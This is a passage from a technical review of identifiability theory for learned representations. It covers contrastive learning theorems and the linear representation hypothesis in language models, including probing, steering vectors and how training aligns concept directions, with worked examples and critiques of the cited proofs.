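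| 20 | 100 | von Mises–Fisher, κ = 10 | 82.1 |
| 5 | 100 | von Mises–Fisher, κ = 50 | 65.5 |
| 5 | 100 | Gaussian | 99.6 |
| 5 | 100 | Laplace | 85.4 |

The last two rows both break the stated assumptions, but only the Laplace distribution lowers the score much. This makes sense because the log-density ratio is linear in z for two Gaussians with the same covariance but not for two Laplace distributions. The low scores for 20 factors and for κ = 50 come from data that satisfy the assumptions, so they reflect finite samples and imperfect training, which a guarantee about the exact optimum doesn't cover. With κ = 50, the samples cluster around the class vectors and leave most of the sphere empty.

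Reizinger and colleagues then trained classifiers on benchmark images with known factors. In dSprites, a set of simple shapes on a plain background, the network learned to classify the shape, and a linear readout of its representation also predicted the shape's scale and position. For a convolutional network, the correlation between predicted and true values rose from 0.62 on raw pixels to 0.92 for scale, and from 0.92 to 0.99 for position. In MPI 3D, another benchmark, the correlation for horizontal position rose from 0.28 to 0.90.

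Their theorem doesn't explain these results. The networks had 512-dimensional representations, so the theorem would require at least 513 classes, but dSprites has only three shapes. A shape in dSprites can also appear anywhere, so its position carries no information about the label, and an optimal classifier could discard it completely. Something else, such as the architecture or the course of training, must explain why these classifiers kept position.

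The test on photographs used ImageNet-X, in which people marked whether an image is unusual in pose, brightness, texture and other respects. Reizinger and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to the last hidden layer of two networks trained on ImageNet. The classifiers predicted most of the marks significantly better than the chance rate of 50 per cent, although brightness and darkness could also be predicted from raw pixels or an untrained network. One of the networks, ResNet50, also falls outside the theorem, because it has only 1,000 classes for its 2,048-dimensional embeddings. The other, a vision transformer of width 768, has enough classes. Even for that network, predicting a yes-or-no mark better than chance is a much weaker result than recovering a factor up to a linear map. Reizinger and colleagues also say that the marks are probably not the true factors.

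### Factors that augmentations change unequally

The von Mises–Fisher assumption requires partners to differ equally in every direction of the factor space. Real augmentations change some factors more than others. For example, a random crop moves an object a long way across the frame but hardly affects what kind of object it is.

We can work out the effect in a simple case. Suppose the factors fill a box, the loss uses squared Euclidean distance, and an augmentation shifts factor i by a Gaussian amount with standard deviation σ_i. To match the distribution of partners, the encoder has to satisfy

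‖h(z) − h(z′)‖²/τ = Σ_i (z_i − z′_i)² / (2σ_i²)

One solution multiplies each factor z_i by √(τ/2)/σ_i, and the others differ from it by a rotation, a reflection or a shift. The embedding is still linearly related to the true factors, but it no longer preserves distances. If the augmentation changes one factor ten times as much as another, the embedding scales that factor by a tenth as much. As σ_i grows, the factor's scale shrinks toward zero, and if the augmentation replaces the factor with an unrelated value, the optimal embedding doesn't depend on it. An encoder whose embeddings must all have the same length generally can't rescale each factor separately, because stretching a sphere in one direction turns it into an ellipsoid.

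In *InfoNCE: Identifying the Gap Between Theory and Practice*, Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2024) proposed a modified loss, AnInfoNCE, that allows different factors to change by different amounts, and proved that it still identifies the factors. It also retained more "style" information, which ordinary contrastive learning tends to lose, but they found a trade-off between recovering style and classifying images well. This suggests that losing some factors is part of what makes standard contrastive learning useful, since a classifier of animals benefits from a representation that ignores the lighting. They add that even their weaker assumptions can fail, for example when the changes aren't Gaussian.

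In their 2021 paper *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, von Kügelgen and colleagues took the loss of factors as their starting point. They define content as the factors that augmentations leave unchanged, and style as those that augmentations may change. Losing style is acceptable if the aim is to recover content as a block, but recovering content alone doesn't support the claim that contrastive learning inverts the whole process that generated the data.

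Partners can also share too much. Two crops of one photograph have the same lighting and viewpoint, and Balestriero and LeCun prove when an encoder will store such accidental properties of the recording. In their idealised setting, an encoder with k coordinates uses at least one of them for an accidental property exactly when partners agree on that property more strongly than on the scene property that ranks k-th in agreement. The choice of training pairs therefore largely determines which factors the model can recover.

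### Can anyone check the symmetry?

Nelson and colleagues object that the required symmetry cannot be validated in practice without access to the true factors. However, a researcher could test one of its consequences on a trained encoder. If the factors are uniform on a sphere and partners vary equally in all directions, the optimal embeddings are a rotated copy of the factors, so they must also be uniform on a sphere, with partners that vary equally in all directions. If the trained embeddings clearly lacked either property, either the assumptions would be wrong or the training would be far from its optimum.

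An encoder can pass the test without being linear in the factor we care about. Suppose that factor is an object's distance from the camera, but partners vary symmetrically in the logarithm of the distance. The encoder would then recover the logarithm, and its embeddings would look exactly as the theorem predicts. We can't determine from the images which of the two is the real factor. The symmetry assumption is partly a decision about how to measure the factors, and the recovered representation is linear only in factors measured that way.

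Some factors don't fit on a sphere or in a box in any units. Reizinger and colleagues give the example of an object's orientation in three dimensions. A full turn returns the object to its starting orientation, and the set of all orientations has a different shape from a sphere. The tense of a sentence takes only a few values, so it doesn't vary continuously.

### Weaker assumptions

Balestriero and LeCun (2026) drop the requirement that factors and partners follow particular distributions. They consider a finite set of world states z and any symmetric rule for pairing them. The encoder minimises the squared distance between partners while keeping its k-dimensional embeddings whitened. At the optimum, it recovers, up to a rotation, the k non-constant functions of the state on which partners agree most. The only further condition is that partners agree strictly more on the k-th function than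 on the next one.

This result covers far more kinds of data, but the recovered functions need not be the factors. When z is uniform on a sphere and its partner follows a von Mises–Fisher distribution around it, the continuous version of the result gives the coordinates of z, in agreement with Zimmermann and colleagues. But suppose there are two factors a and b, each uniform between 0 and 1, and partners differ by small random steps that reflect at the ends. The functions of a alone that are most stable between partners are cos(πa) and then cos(2πa). If the typical step in b is more than twice the step in a, cos(2πa) is also more stable than any function of b. An encoder with two coordinates would then store cos(πa) and cos(2πa), and nothing about b.

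Nelson and colleagues replace the assumption about the distribution of pairs with one about the generating function φ, so their result for autoencoders needs no pairs. They assume that φ satisfies the low-distortion condition from their theorem about middle layers. If the decoder also satisfies it and the reconstruction is perfect, the learned representation approximately matches the factors, up to a rigid map. This assumption about φ is also demanding for images measured in pixels. Moving a large, bright object slightly to the left changes many pixel values, while moving a small, dim one the same distance changes few. Distances in the data then depend on the object's size and brightness as well as on how far it moved, and measuring the effect of size and brightness requires the true factors.

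## Which linear properties must all models with the same predictions share?

The theorems about contrastive learning compare a representation with the factors that generated the data. Nobody has a list of such factors for text, but researchers have repeatedly found concepts that correspond to directions in a language model's representation space. For example, the vector from "easy" to "easiest" tends to be parallel to the vector from "lucky" to "luckiest". The linear representation hypothesis is that language models encode concepts as directions or linear subspaces.

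This kind of linearity is a pattern within one model, whereas linear equivalence relates two models. These properties are connected because a linear map between models preserves some geometric patterns and destroys others. Marconato and colleagues worked out which patterns must appear in every model that makes the same predictions.

### Three senses of the hypothesis

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three things that people mean by a linear representation:

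- **Subspace:** the differences between "woman" and "man", "queen" and "king", and all similar pairs lie along one line.
- **Measurement:** a linear probe can read the concept. For instance, the log-odds that the next word is French are a linear function of the embedding.
- **Intervention:** adding a fixed vector to the embedding changes the concept, such as the language of the output, and leaves other concepts alone.

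They define a concept as something that can vary in isolation, and they specify it by pairs of outputs that differ only in that concept. Gender, for example, corresponds to pairs such as ("king", "queen") and ("man", "woman"). Gender and language can vary independently, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations.

The softmax form connects the three senses. Suppose that for every such pair the difference between the unembeddings is a positive multiple of one vector w. Then

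log [p("queen"|x) / p("king"|x)] = f(x)·(g("queen") − g("king")) = α f(x)·w

where the number α depends on the pair but w does not. The subspace sense, applied to unembeddings, therefore implies the measurement sense. However, w may differ from the weights of a probe that someone trains on labelled text. If French texts were more often about men, the trained probe could use the language as a clue to gender, while w would not include it.

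In the intervention sense, a concept is changed by adding a multiple t of a vector v to the embedding f(x). This changes each log-ratio f(x)·d by t v·d, where d is the difference between the two unembeddings. To change gender but not language, v needs a positive inner product with the gender direction and a zero inner product with the language direction. If the gender direction is (1, 0) and the language direction is (1, 1), the vector (1, −1) works, whereas adding the gender direction would also change the language. The direction for steering a concept can therefore differ from the direction for reading it, even in the same model.

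Park and colleagues prove that a steering vector can also come from pairs of contexts, such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". The contexts in each pair must differ only in their effect on the target concept, and the difference between their embeddings must point the same way for every pair.

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends the definitions to features with no natural opposite, such as whether the output is about an animal. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) divides the hypothesis differently, into linear representation, in which features combine linearly to form an activation, and linear accessibility, in which a linear readout can recover them. It finds a measurable gap between what linear and nonlinear readouts can achieve.

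### Parallel differences and proportional log-ratios

Marconato and colleagues translate the subspace sense into a statement about probabilities. The differences g("easiest") − g("easy") and g("luckiest") − g("lucky") are parallel, within the subspace that affects the predictions, exactly when there is a non-zero number β such that, for every context s,

log [p("easiest"|s) / p("easy"|s)] = β log [p("luckiest"|s) / p("lucky"|s)]

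To prove this, call the two differences d₁ and d₂. The log-ratios are f(s)·d₁ and f(s)·d₂. If d₁ = βd₂, the equation follows immediately. Conversely, if the equation holds for every context, then

f(s)·(d₁ − βd₂) = 0 for every s

The vector d₁ − βd₂ is therefore orthogonal to all embeddings. If the embeddings span the space, this vector is zero, so the differences d₁ and d₂ are parallel. If they don't, it can be non-zero, but only in directions that don't affect the predictions. Projecting onto V, the part of the unembedding space that does affect the predictions, removes these directions and leaves P_V d₁ = βP_V d₂, which is the definition of "parallel in V".

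If a context makes "luckiest" ten times as probable as "lucky", it makes "easiest" ten times as probable as "easy" when β = 1, and a hundred times as probable when β = 2. The equation has to hold in every context. But the words "take it" strongly favour "easy" over "easiest" because of the idiom "take it easy", and "lucky" has no such idiom. Exact parallelism is therefore unlikely in a good language model, and the parallels that researchers report are approximate.

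The lemma does not depend on meaning. Marconato and colleagues point out that the differences between random strings of characters could also be parallel if the probabilities had the right symmetry. They suggest that the parallels between meaningful words come from regularities in human writing.

The lemma also shows which vectors are parallel in all equivalent models. Its equation contains only probabilities, so if it holds for one model, it holds for every model with the same predictions. Marconato and colleagues prove that any two vectors in the span of the unembedding differences are parallel in V if and only if the corresponding vectors in an equivalent model are parallel in V′.

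This guarantee does not hold outside V. In the earlier model of width three, where only the first coordinate affects the predictions, the unembedding differences (1, 0, 5) and (2, 0, −3) are parallel in V because their log-ratios are always in the proportion one to two. But the angle between them in the full space is 135 degrees. Setting the third coordinate of every unembedding to zero would make them parallel there too, without changing any probability.

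The same reasoning works for embeddings. If a model satisfies the diversity condition, then f(x₁) − f(x₀) = β(f(x₃) − f(x₂)) exactly when moving from x₀ to x₁ changes every log-ratio by β times as much as moving from x₂ to x₃. So if replacing "he" with "she" shifts the embeddings of two contexts in parallel directions, it does so in every equivalent model of the same width.

### Questions as linear maps

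Probing is harder to express in terms of the model's predictions, because a label such as "English" isn't part of them. Marconato and colleagues solve this by appending a question q, such as "Is the text written in English?", to the context s, which gives the combined text sq. The model's answer depends on f(sq), while a probe has access only to f(s). Relational linearity holds when an affine map takes f(s) to the relevant part of f(sq).

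To define it, choose a subspace Γ that contains the differences between the unembeddings of the possible answers. Here Γ is the line spanned by e = g("yes") − g("no"). The model linearly represents q on Γ if there are a matrix R and a vector r such that, for every context s,

P_Γ f(sq) = P_Γ (R f(s) + r)

The idea goes back to Paccanaro and Hinton, who in 2001 represented entities as vectors and relations as matrices. Multiplying the vector for "Jimi Hendrix" by the matrix for "plays" would give the vector for "the guitar".

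A model need not have this property. A transformer computes f(sq) by running on the longer text, and attention lets it use every earlier token. It computes f(s) before the question appears, and only to predict the token right after s. An English context makes English words more likely to come next, so f(s) probably carries information about the language. Whether the text contains a plus sign may have little effect on the next word, so f(s) might not contain that information. The model could still answer a question about the plus sign correctly by attending to the earlier tokens, but no affine map could compute the answer from f(s).

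At the other extreme, some questions satisfy the definition trivially. If q is the instruction to reply "42" whatever the context s, f(sq) can be the same for every s, and R can be zero.

Linear probing follows from the definition in one line. Since e lies in Γ,

log [p("yes"|sq) / p("no"|sq)] = e·f(sq) = e·(R f(s) + r) = w·f(s) + b

with w = Rᵀe and b = e·r. This is a logistic regression on f(s). If w·f(s) + b is 3 for some context, the model will favour "yes" over "no" by about 20 to 1 once the question follows. With more than two possible answers, the same steps give one weight vector per answer and a softmax over them. For a yes-or-no question the implication also runs backwards, because any w and b that satisfy the equation supply a suitable R and r. Relational linearity then means just that a linear probe exists for the model's own answer.

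Unlike the probes in most experiments, such a probe predicts the model's answer, which matches the truth only if the model answers correctly. It also must give the exact log-odds, while experimenters usually check only whether a flat boundary separates the two classes. If the log-odds were the cube of a linear function of f(s), a linear classifier would still predict every answer correctly, but relational linearity would fail.

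The subspace sense also has a relational version. For example, the difference between the unembeddings of "Rome" and "Roma" might encode the language of a text s. In the simplest case, the log-ratio of the probabilities of "Rome" and "Roma" after s would equal, up to a constant, the log-ratio of the probabilities of "English" and "Italian" after s followed by a question about its language. Marconato and colleagues show that relational linearity implies a general form of this property, provided that the directions the probe reads lie in the span of the unembedding differences.

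The paper also defines a version of steering in which a vector v changes the answer to one question but not the answers to several others. For yes-or-no questions with probe directions w₀, w₁, w₂ and so on, v must satisfy v·w₀ ≠ 0 and v·wᵢ = 0 for every other direction wᵢ. Such a v exists exactly when w₀ is not a linear combination of the other directions. The paper's condition only rules out that w₀ is a multiple of one of them, which is too weak when there are several other questions. If w₀ = w₁ + w₂, the condition holds, but any v orthogonal to w₁ and w₂ is also orthogonal to w₀.

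This definition describes the geometry of the embeddings, not the effect of editing them. In a transformer, computation at later positions uses the middle-layer vectors of earlier positions but not their final embeddings. Adding v to f(s) would therefore change the prediction right after s, but not the answer to a question that comes later.

### The all-or-none theorem

Suppose that two models make the same predictions and that the first linearly represents q on Γ. Marconato and colleagues prove that the second model also linearly represents q, on the corresponding subspace Γ′, if two conditions hold:

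- Γ lies in V.
- The directions that the probe reads, which are the vectors Rᵀγ for γ in Γ, lie in U, the corresponding part of the embedding space.

The second model then meets the same conditions, so the argument also works in reverse. Either all models with these predictions have the property in the part of the representation that matters, or none do.

The proof is short when the models have equal width and satisfy the diversity condition. Then f′ = Af, and each γ in Γ corresponds to γ′ = A⁻ᵀγ in the other model. Inner products don't change, so

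γ′·f′(sq) = γ·f(sq) = γ·(R f(s) + r) = γ′·(ARA⁻¹ f′(s) + Ar)

The second model therefore satisfies the definition with the matrix ARA⁻¹ and the vector Ar. The probe direction w becomes A⁻ᵀw, and a steering vector v becomes Av. Their inner product stays the same, so the steering vector has the same effect on each answer's predicted log-odds as before. Both conditions hold in this case because U and V are the whole space.

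We can also explain the result without matrices. In a diverse model of width M, the embedding f(s) is a linear recoding of M log-ratios of next-token probabilities. The probe equation therefore means that the log-odds of "yes" after the question equal a constant plus a fixed weighted sum of the log-ratios right after s. The sum might give a large weight to the log-ratio of "the" to "il". One can test this claim using only the output probabilities, so the result is the same for all equivalent models.

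Without diversity, the condition on U is essential. In the model of width three, every embedding has the form (a, b, 0), and b does not affect the prediction right after s. Suppose b(s) nevertheless equals the log-odds of "yes" after sq, so that a probe can read the answer from b. An equivalent model could store b³ instead. The log-odds would then be the cube root of a coordinate, which no affine map could recover unless the information was also available elsewhere or b took very few values. Another equivalent model could store b², which would lose the distinction between "yes" and "no", or store nothing.

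The condition on V is less restrictive. In the same model, let the difference between "yes" and "no" be (1, 0, 1), which lies outside V. Its last coordinate never affects a log-ratio, so we can replace the difference with (1, 0, 0), which lies in V, and apply the theorem. The inner product of (1, 0, 1) with an embedding is a, which is generally not zero. Marconato and colleagues remark that relational linearity is trivial whenever Γ is not contained in V, because the inner products with the embeddings would all be zero, but this is true only of vectors orthogonal to every embedding.

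*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as equivalent. The all-or-none theorem fits this description. If we treat all models with the same predictions as equivalent, we can ask whether a linear probe exists or whether two differences are parallel in V, but not whether two concepts are at right angles, because an invertible matrix can change the angle between any two vectors that aren't parallel.

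### What the theorem explains

The theorem explains why a linear property of one model recurs in equivalent models, but not why the first model has it. It would hold even if no language model had any linear properties. Marconato and colleagues state that they study the ubiquity of these properties rather than their origin, and they leave open how the properties emerge, "if they do at all". Explaining the origin requires assumptions about text or training that are not part of the theorem.

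Even as an explanation of why linear features are so common, the theorem has a narrow scope. It covers only models with the same predictions, but researchers find these features across models with different predictions and often different vocabularies. It also concerns final embeddings, while much of the evidence comes from middle layers. Hernandez and colleagues, for example, found relational linearity in the hidden layers of transformers. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories of language models, nevertheless presents the theorem as addressing the universality of linear features.

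Models with similar predictions need not have similar linear properties, because parallelism depends on log-ratios, which can differ greatly even when the probabilities are close. Suppose that in some context two models both give "easy" a probability of 0.01, but one gives "easiest" 0.001 and the other gives it 0.0001. If they otherwise differ as little as possible, the total variation distance between their predictions is only about 0.001, but the ratio of "easiest" to "easy" differs by a factor of ten. Similar training text probably does give models similar regularities, but that is an empirical claim that doesn't follow from the theorem.

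### The puzzle of the principal components

If equal predictions fully explained why linear properties recur across models, only the properties shared by all models with the same predictions should recur. Marconato and colleagues find an apparent counterexample in plots made with principal component analysis, which researchers often use to display representations along the few directions in which they vary most. In many of these plots, differences between related words or statements are visibly parallel.

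The theory doesn't predict this, because it guarantees parallelism only within V. An equivalent model could have distortions of any size outside U and V. Large distortions would account for most of the variance, so the first principal components would show them and hide the parallel differences. Since the plots do show parallel differences, the distortions in those models must be small.

One of their examples is weaker than the others because it comes from Word2Vec, which is outside the softmax family. The puzzle remains for language models, and Marconato and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The models may satisfy the diversity condition at the width their designers chose, which would rule out irrelevant distortions. Alternatively, the architecture or the training algorithm may make some of the equivalent models more likely than others.

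The first explanation is easy to check for an open model by computing the dimensions that its embeddings and unembedding differences span. This explanation would be enough if the differences were exactly parallel, because invertible matrices and the projection onto a plot both keep parallel vectors parallel. But real differences are only approximately parallel, and an invertible matrix can destroy approximate parallelism. For example, the unembedding differences (1, 0.01) and (1, −0.01) are about one degree apart. An equivalent model can multiply the second coordinate of every unembedding by 1,000 and divide that of every embedding by 1,000. The differences become (1, 10) and (1, −10), which are 169 degrees apart, but the model's probabilities don't change.

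So even when two diverse models have equal width and make the same predictions, differences that are nearly parallel in one model's plot can be nearly opposite in the other's. Plots with nearly parallel differences recur nonetheless, which suggests that training or architecture also limits how far equivalent models stretch some directions relative to others. Nelson and colleagues' comparison of two Pythia models also suggests this, since a rigid map related the models' embeddings almost as well as an unrestricted linear map did.

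Log-ratios give a measure of approximate parallelism that doesn't depend on such stretching. In the example, the two log-ratios differ by 0.02 times the second coordinate of the original embedding, and this difference is the same in both models. How closely the log-ratios match over a given sample of contexts is the same in all equivalent models, while the angle between the vectors also depends on which of those models training produced.

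## Does next-token prediction recover human-interpretable concepts?

The all-or-none theorem does not explain why any model has linear properties. The two main attempts at an explanation both assume that hidden discrete concepts, such as gender or tense, underlie the context and the next token. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran et al., 2024) argues that training pushes the vectors for each concept to align. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong et al., 2025) derives a formula in which the embedding is roughly a linear function of the log posteriors, the logarithms of the concepts' probabilities given the context.

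### A token for every combination of concepts

Jiang and colleagues assume that every concept is binary and that each combination of concept values has its own token. With two concepts, gender and royalty, the tokens are "man", "woman", "king" and "queen". A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows at most 15 concepts, so this is a toy model of language. The concepts may depend on one another, and a context determines some of them and leaves the others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines royalty but not gender, so the probability of "queen" is the probability that a royal person is female.

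Their first result is about log-odds. Let Δ be the unembedding difference between two tokens that differ only in gender. Suppose that the log-odds between the two tokens equal the same number k for every such pair and in every context that leaves gender open. Then f(x)·Δ = k for all these contexts and pairs. By the lemma about proportional log-ratios, with β = 1 and restricted to these contexts, the differences for all pairs have the same projection onto the span of the contexts' embeddings. If a concept depends directly on r others, a similar argument shows that its projected differences lie in a subspace of at most 2ʳ dimensions.

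This result is weaker than it seems, because the projection keeps only directions used by contexts that do not determine gender. It can therefore remove the direction in which other contexts determine gender. If both genders are equally likely, k is zero and the projected differences are all zero vectors, which are only trivially parallel.

The condition on log-odds also covers tokens that the context rules out. Jiang and colleagues state that the condition holds for a well-trained model when the concepts are independent, but this is true only for tokens the context allows. In a context that requires a female word, "king" and "man" both have a true probability of zero, so accurate predictions don't determine the ratio of the probabilities the model gives them.

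For example, let gender and royalty be independent and evenly balanced, and take these unembeddings:

g(king) = (−1, 1), g(queen) = (1, 1), g(man) = (−2, −1), g(woman) = (2, −1)

A context that gives no information about the next token has the embedding (0, 0), which makes all four tokens equally likely. A context that requires a female word has the embedding (20, 10), which gives "queen" and "woman" scores of 30, "king" −10 and "man" −50. A context that requires a royal word has the embedding (0, 10). With suitable embeddings for the remaining contexts, every predicted probability is within 0.0001 of the true one. But the difference from "man" to "king" is (1, 2) and the difference from "woman" to "queen" is (−1, 2), which are 53 degrees apart. A model can therefore predict almost perfectly without representing royalty as a single direction.

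### How gradient descent aligns the differences

Jiang and colleagues call the log-odds condition stringent, and they turn to training for a second explanation. When a context settles gender, tokens of the wrong gender have probability zero, so training keeps pushing the scores apart, as it does for any token that never occurs. They isolate the part of the loss that does this. For a token pair with difference Δ (female minus male), it is

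exp(−Δ·f₁) + exp(Δ·f₀)

where f₁ and f₀ are the embeddings of two contexts that settle gender as female and as male, and settle nothing else.

If the embeddings are fixed, every gradient step adds a combination of f₁ and −f₀ to Δ. The sum of these steps grows without limit, so the starting value of Δ matters less and less. An existing theorem on losses of this kind shows that the direction of Δ approaches the one that separates f₁ from f₀ by the widest margin. That direction is the same for every token pair, so all the gender differences become parallel.

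Suppose f₁ = (1, 0) and f₀ = (−1, 0), and the differences between the tokens in two pairs start as the opposite vectors (0, 1) and (0, −1). Training changes only the first coordinate, which grows equally in both differences. The cosine between them is 0.8 when that coordinate reaches 3 and 0.98 when it reaches 10. But the coordinate grows logarithmically with training time, so going from 3 to 10 takes over a thousand times as long as reaching 3.

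When embeddings and unembeddings train together, they also align with each other. The simpler loss exp(−u·v) shows why. A gradient step adds a small multiple s of v to u and the same multiple of u to v. This multiplies u + v by 1 + s and u − v by 1 − s, so both vectors turn toward the direction of their sum. Jiang and colleagues prove that the gender differences line up with one another and with f₁ − f₀ if the vectors start out orthogonal, with equal lengths within each of the two groups. Random high-dimensional vectors nearly satisfy this condition.

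Unlike the identifiability theorems, this argument describes how training can select among models that make the same predictions, so it could help explain why nearly parallel differences recur in plots of different models.

However, the proof covers one concept and two contexts, and in full training many other contexts affect the same vectors. Jiang and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a three-concept example. If the model learns only from contexts that involve the first two concepts, the direction of the second changes with the value of the first. Training on a wider range of contexts removes this dependence.

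### Simulations and tests on LLaMA-2

Jiang and colleagues tested the theory on data they generated from random concept graphs. Their models used lookup tables for f and g, so no network architecture could favour linear structure. The table gives the average cosine between difference vectors for the same concept.

| Training data | Concepts | Among unembeddings | Among embeddings | Between the two |
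|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens and contexts | 3 | 0.972 | 0.982 | 0.980 |
| All tokens and contexts | 7 | 0.995 | 0.972 | 0.981 |
| At most 50 patterns of settled concepts | 10 | 0.974 | 0.946 | 0.959 |
| Some combinations have no token | 10 | 0.951 | 0.777 | 0.855 |
| Some combinations have no token | 12 | 0.896 | 0.551 | 0.696 |

The alignment also persisted with a different optimiser and with moderate reductions in width. It weakened most when some combinations had no token, the case closest to real vocabularies. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the larger models were undertrained, or that the missing combinations created extra zero probabilities that disturbed the alignment.

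Jiang and colleagues also offer a reason why unrelated concepts have perpendicular directions. If royalty has no bearing on gender, establishing whether the next word is royal leaves the log-odds of its gender unchanged. The resulting shift in the embedding is therefore perpendicular to the difference between male and female unembeddings. If each concept has the same direction in both spaces, the two concepts' directions are perpendicular too. In the simulations, even dependent concepts had nearly perpendicular directions, so this argument can't be the whole explanation. They found the same pattern in LLaMA-2, an open language model from Meta. But in its 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of only about 0.016, so near-perpendicularity needs little explanation.

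The more distinctive prediction is that embedding and unembedding directions agree. To test this, Jiang and colleagues took sentences in two languages, such as French and Spanish, and averaged the differences between their embeddings. They then compared this average with the average unembedding differences for 27 concepts that Park and colleagues had defined by word pairs. Similarity was high for the matching language concept, nearly as high for related language concepts, and low for unrelated concepts.

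Most competent models would show this ranking, however they were trained. The inner product

(f(x₁) − f(x₀))·(g(y₁) − g(y₀))

is the change in the log-odds of y₁ against y₀ when context x₁ replaces x₀. It is positive whenever a Spanish context makes Spanish words more likely. Only the size of the cosine is evidence about gradient descent, and the theory has it tending to 1.

A second test used Winograd schemas, which are pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two, such as two sentences about a table and a doorway, one with "too wide" and the other with "too narrow". The average cosine was 0.042 between matching embedding and unembedding differences and 0.011 between non-matching ones. Jiang and colleagues regard this partial alignment as strong support for their theory and attribute the low values to the complexity of language. The values are more consistent with a weak tendency to align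 than with the near-complete alignment in the simulations.

### Embeddings as log posteriors

Liu and colleagues object to earlier models, including the one by Jiang and colleagues, because they assume that one can read the concepts off the text. Different combinations of concepts can produce the same sentence, and a speaker's intent may leave no trace in the words. Their own model allows this. Let c be a complete combination of concept values, with n possible combinations. The concepts may depend on one another in any way and need not be binary. The main assumption is that once c is known, the context contains no further information about the next token:

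p(y|x, c) = p(y|c)

This requires c to contain a lot of information. For example, the next piece of text after "San Fran" depends on the exact letters so far, so c has to include them as well as the topic and tone.

The derivation begins with Bayes' rule. For any combination c that is possible given x and y,

log p(y|x) = log p(c|x) + log p(y|c) − log p(c|x, y)

The left-hand side doesn't depend on c, so we can average the right-hand side over c with any weights. Liu and colleagues use p(c|y), the probability of each combination given the token alone:

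log p(y|x) = Σ_c p(c|y) log p(c|x) + b(y) − h(x, y)

Here b(y) is the average of log p(y|c), which doesn't depend on the context, and h(x, y) is the average of log p(c|x, y).

Now suppose that the language model predicts the true probabilities. Subtracting the equation for a pivot token y₀ removes the softmax normaliser, as in the linear identifiability proof:

f(x)·d(y) = Σ_c [p(c|y) − p(c|y₀)] log p(c|x) + b(y) − b(y₀) − [h(x, y) − h(x, y₀)]

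The diversity condition enters at this point. It provides M tokens whose unembedding differences form an invertible matrix L. Let S be the matrix whose rows contain the numbers p(c|y) − p(c|y₀) for these tokens, and let λ(x) be the vector of all n log posteriors log p(c|x). Stacking the M equations and solving for the embedding gives

f(x) = A λ(x) + b − L⁻ᵀ r(x), with A = L⁻ᵀ S

where b is a fixed vector and r(x) contains the differences between the h terms. As long as all the logarithms are finite, this equation is exact. The approximation consists of dropping r(x), which leaves an embedding that is a linear function of the log posteriors plus a constant.

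Diverse unembeddings make L invertible, but they don't ensure that A preserves the information in λ(x). That requires a separate assumption about S, namely that the concepts influence the tokens in enough different ways. If two combinations of concepts produced the same token probabilities, their columns in S would be proportional, and the embedding could not distinguish them.

A also can't be invertible. Each row of S is the difference between two probability distributions, so it sums to zero, and A therefore sends any vector with equal entries to zero. The ICLR 2026 abstract of *I Predict Therefore I Am* has the phrase "invertible linear transformation", but the current abstract has only "linear". At best, A has rank n − 1, which loses no information because the probabilities have to sum to 1. But this rank requires a representation with at least n − 1 dimensions, and 4,096 dimensions are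 enough for the unrestricted joint posterior of only 12 binary concepts.

### When the remainder disappears

Liu and colleagues measure how far the text hides the concepts by ε, the probability that c differs from its most likely value given the context and the next token. They claim that the remainder r(x) is zero when ε = 0. For the logarithms to be finite, however, the context must allow every combination that the token allows. In that case ε can be zero only if the token alone reveals c. The derivation then becomes very short. If c(y) is the combination that token y reveals,

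p(y|x) = p(c(y)|x) p(y|c(y))

and taking logarithms gives the linear formula directly. So the exact result holds in the case that Liu and colleagues wanted to go beyond, where one can read the concepts off the token.

For small positive ε, the result also requires p(c|y) and p(c|y₀) to be close in total variation distance, and log p(c|x, y) and log p(c|x, y₀) to differ by at most a small number δ for every c. The remainder then tends to zero as ε and δ do.

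The trouble is that these conditions also remove the signal. By Bayes' rule,

log p(c|x, y) − log p(c|x, y₀) = log [p(y|c)/p(y₀|c)] − log [p(y|x)/p(y₀|x)]

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the context. If the left-hand side is always within δ of zero, the log-ratio log [p(y|x)/p(y₀|x)] can differ by at most 2δ between any two contexts that allow the same combination c. With δ = 0.01, the odds between the two tokens would change by no more than about 2 per cent between such contexts. The embedding encodes these log-ratios, so as δ shrinks, the variation in the embedding shrinks along with the error. The proof therefore doesn't show that the error is small relative to that variation.

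Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the total variation condition is hard to verify and that a more general one may be able to replace it. Without a better condition, the linear formula is well supported when the concepts can be determined from the tokens, but not in the more general setting.

### What the formula means for two concepts

Take two binary concepts, whether the next word is French or English and whether it is formal or informal. If the formula holds and A loses no information, a linear readout of the embedding can compute any difference between the log posteriors of the four combinations.

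If the two concepts are independent given the context, the joint posterior is a product, and its logarithm is a sum:

log p(French, formal|x) − log p(English, formal|x) = log p(French|x) − log p(English|x)

The left-hand side is linear in the embedding, so one probe can read the log-odds of French exactly, and another can read the log-odds of formality. In this case there is one direction per concept.

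If the concepts are dependent given the context, the probability of French is a sum of two joint probabilities, and the logarithm of a sum is not linear in the separate logarithms. Consider two contexts with these posteriors:

| Context | French, formal | French, informal | English, formal | English, informal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Second | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.49 |

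French has a probability of 0.5 in both contexts, so the correct log-odds are zero. A probe that averages the French–English difference over formal and informal words gives zero in the first context but 1.27 in the second, or odds of about 3.6 to 1. Any other linear probe that is correct for independent concepts differs from this one only by a multiple of the log-ratio that measures their dependence. That multiple would have to be zero in the first context and nonzero in the second, so no linear probe is correct in every case.

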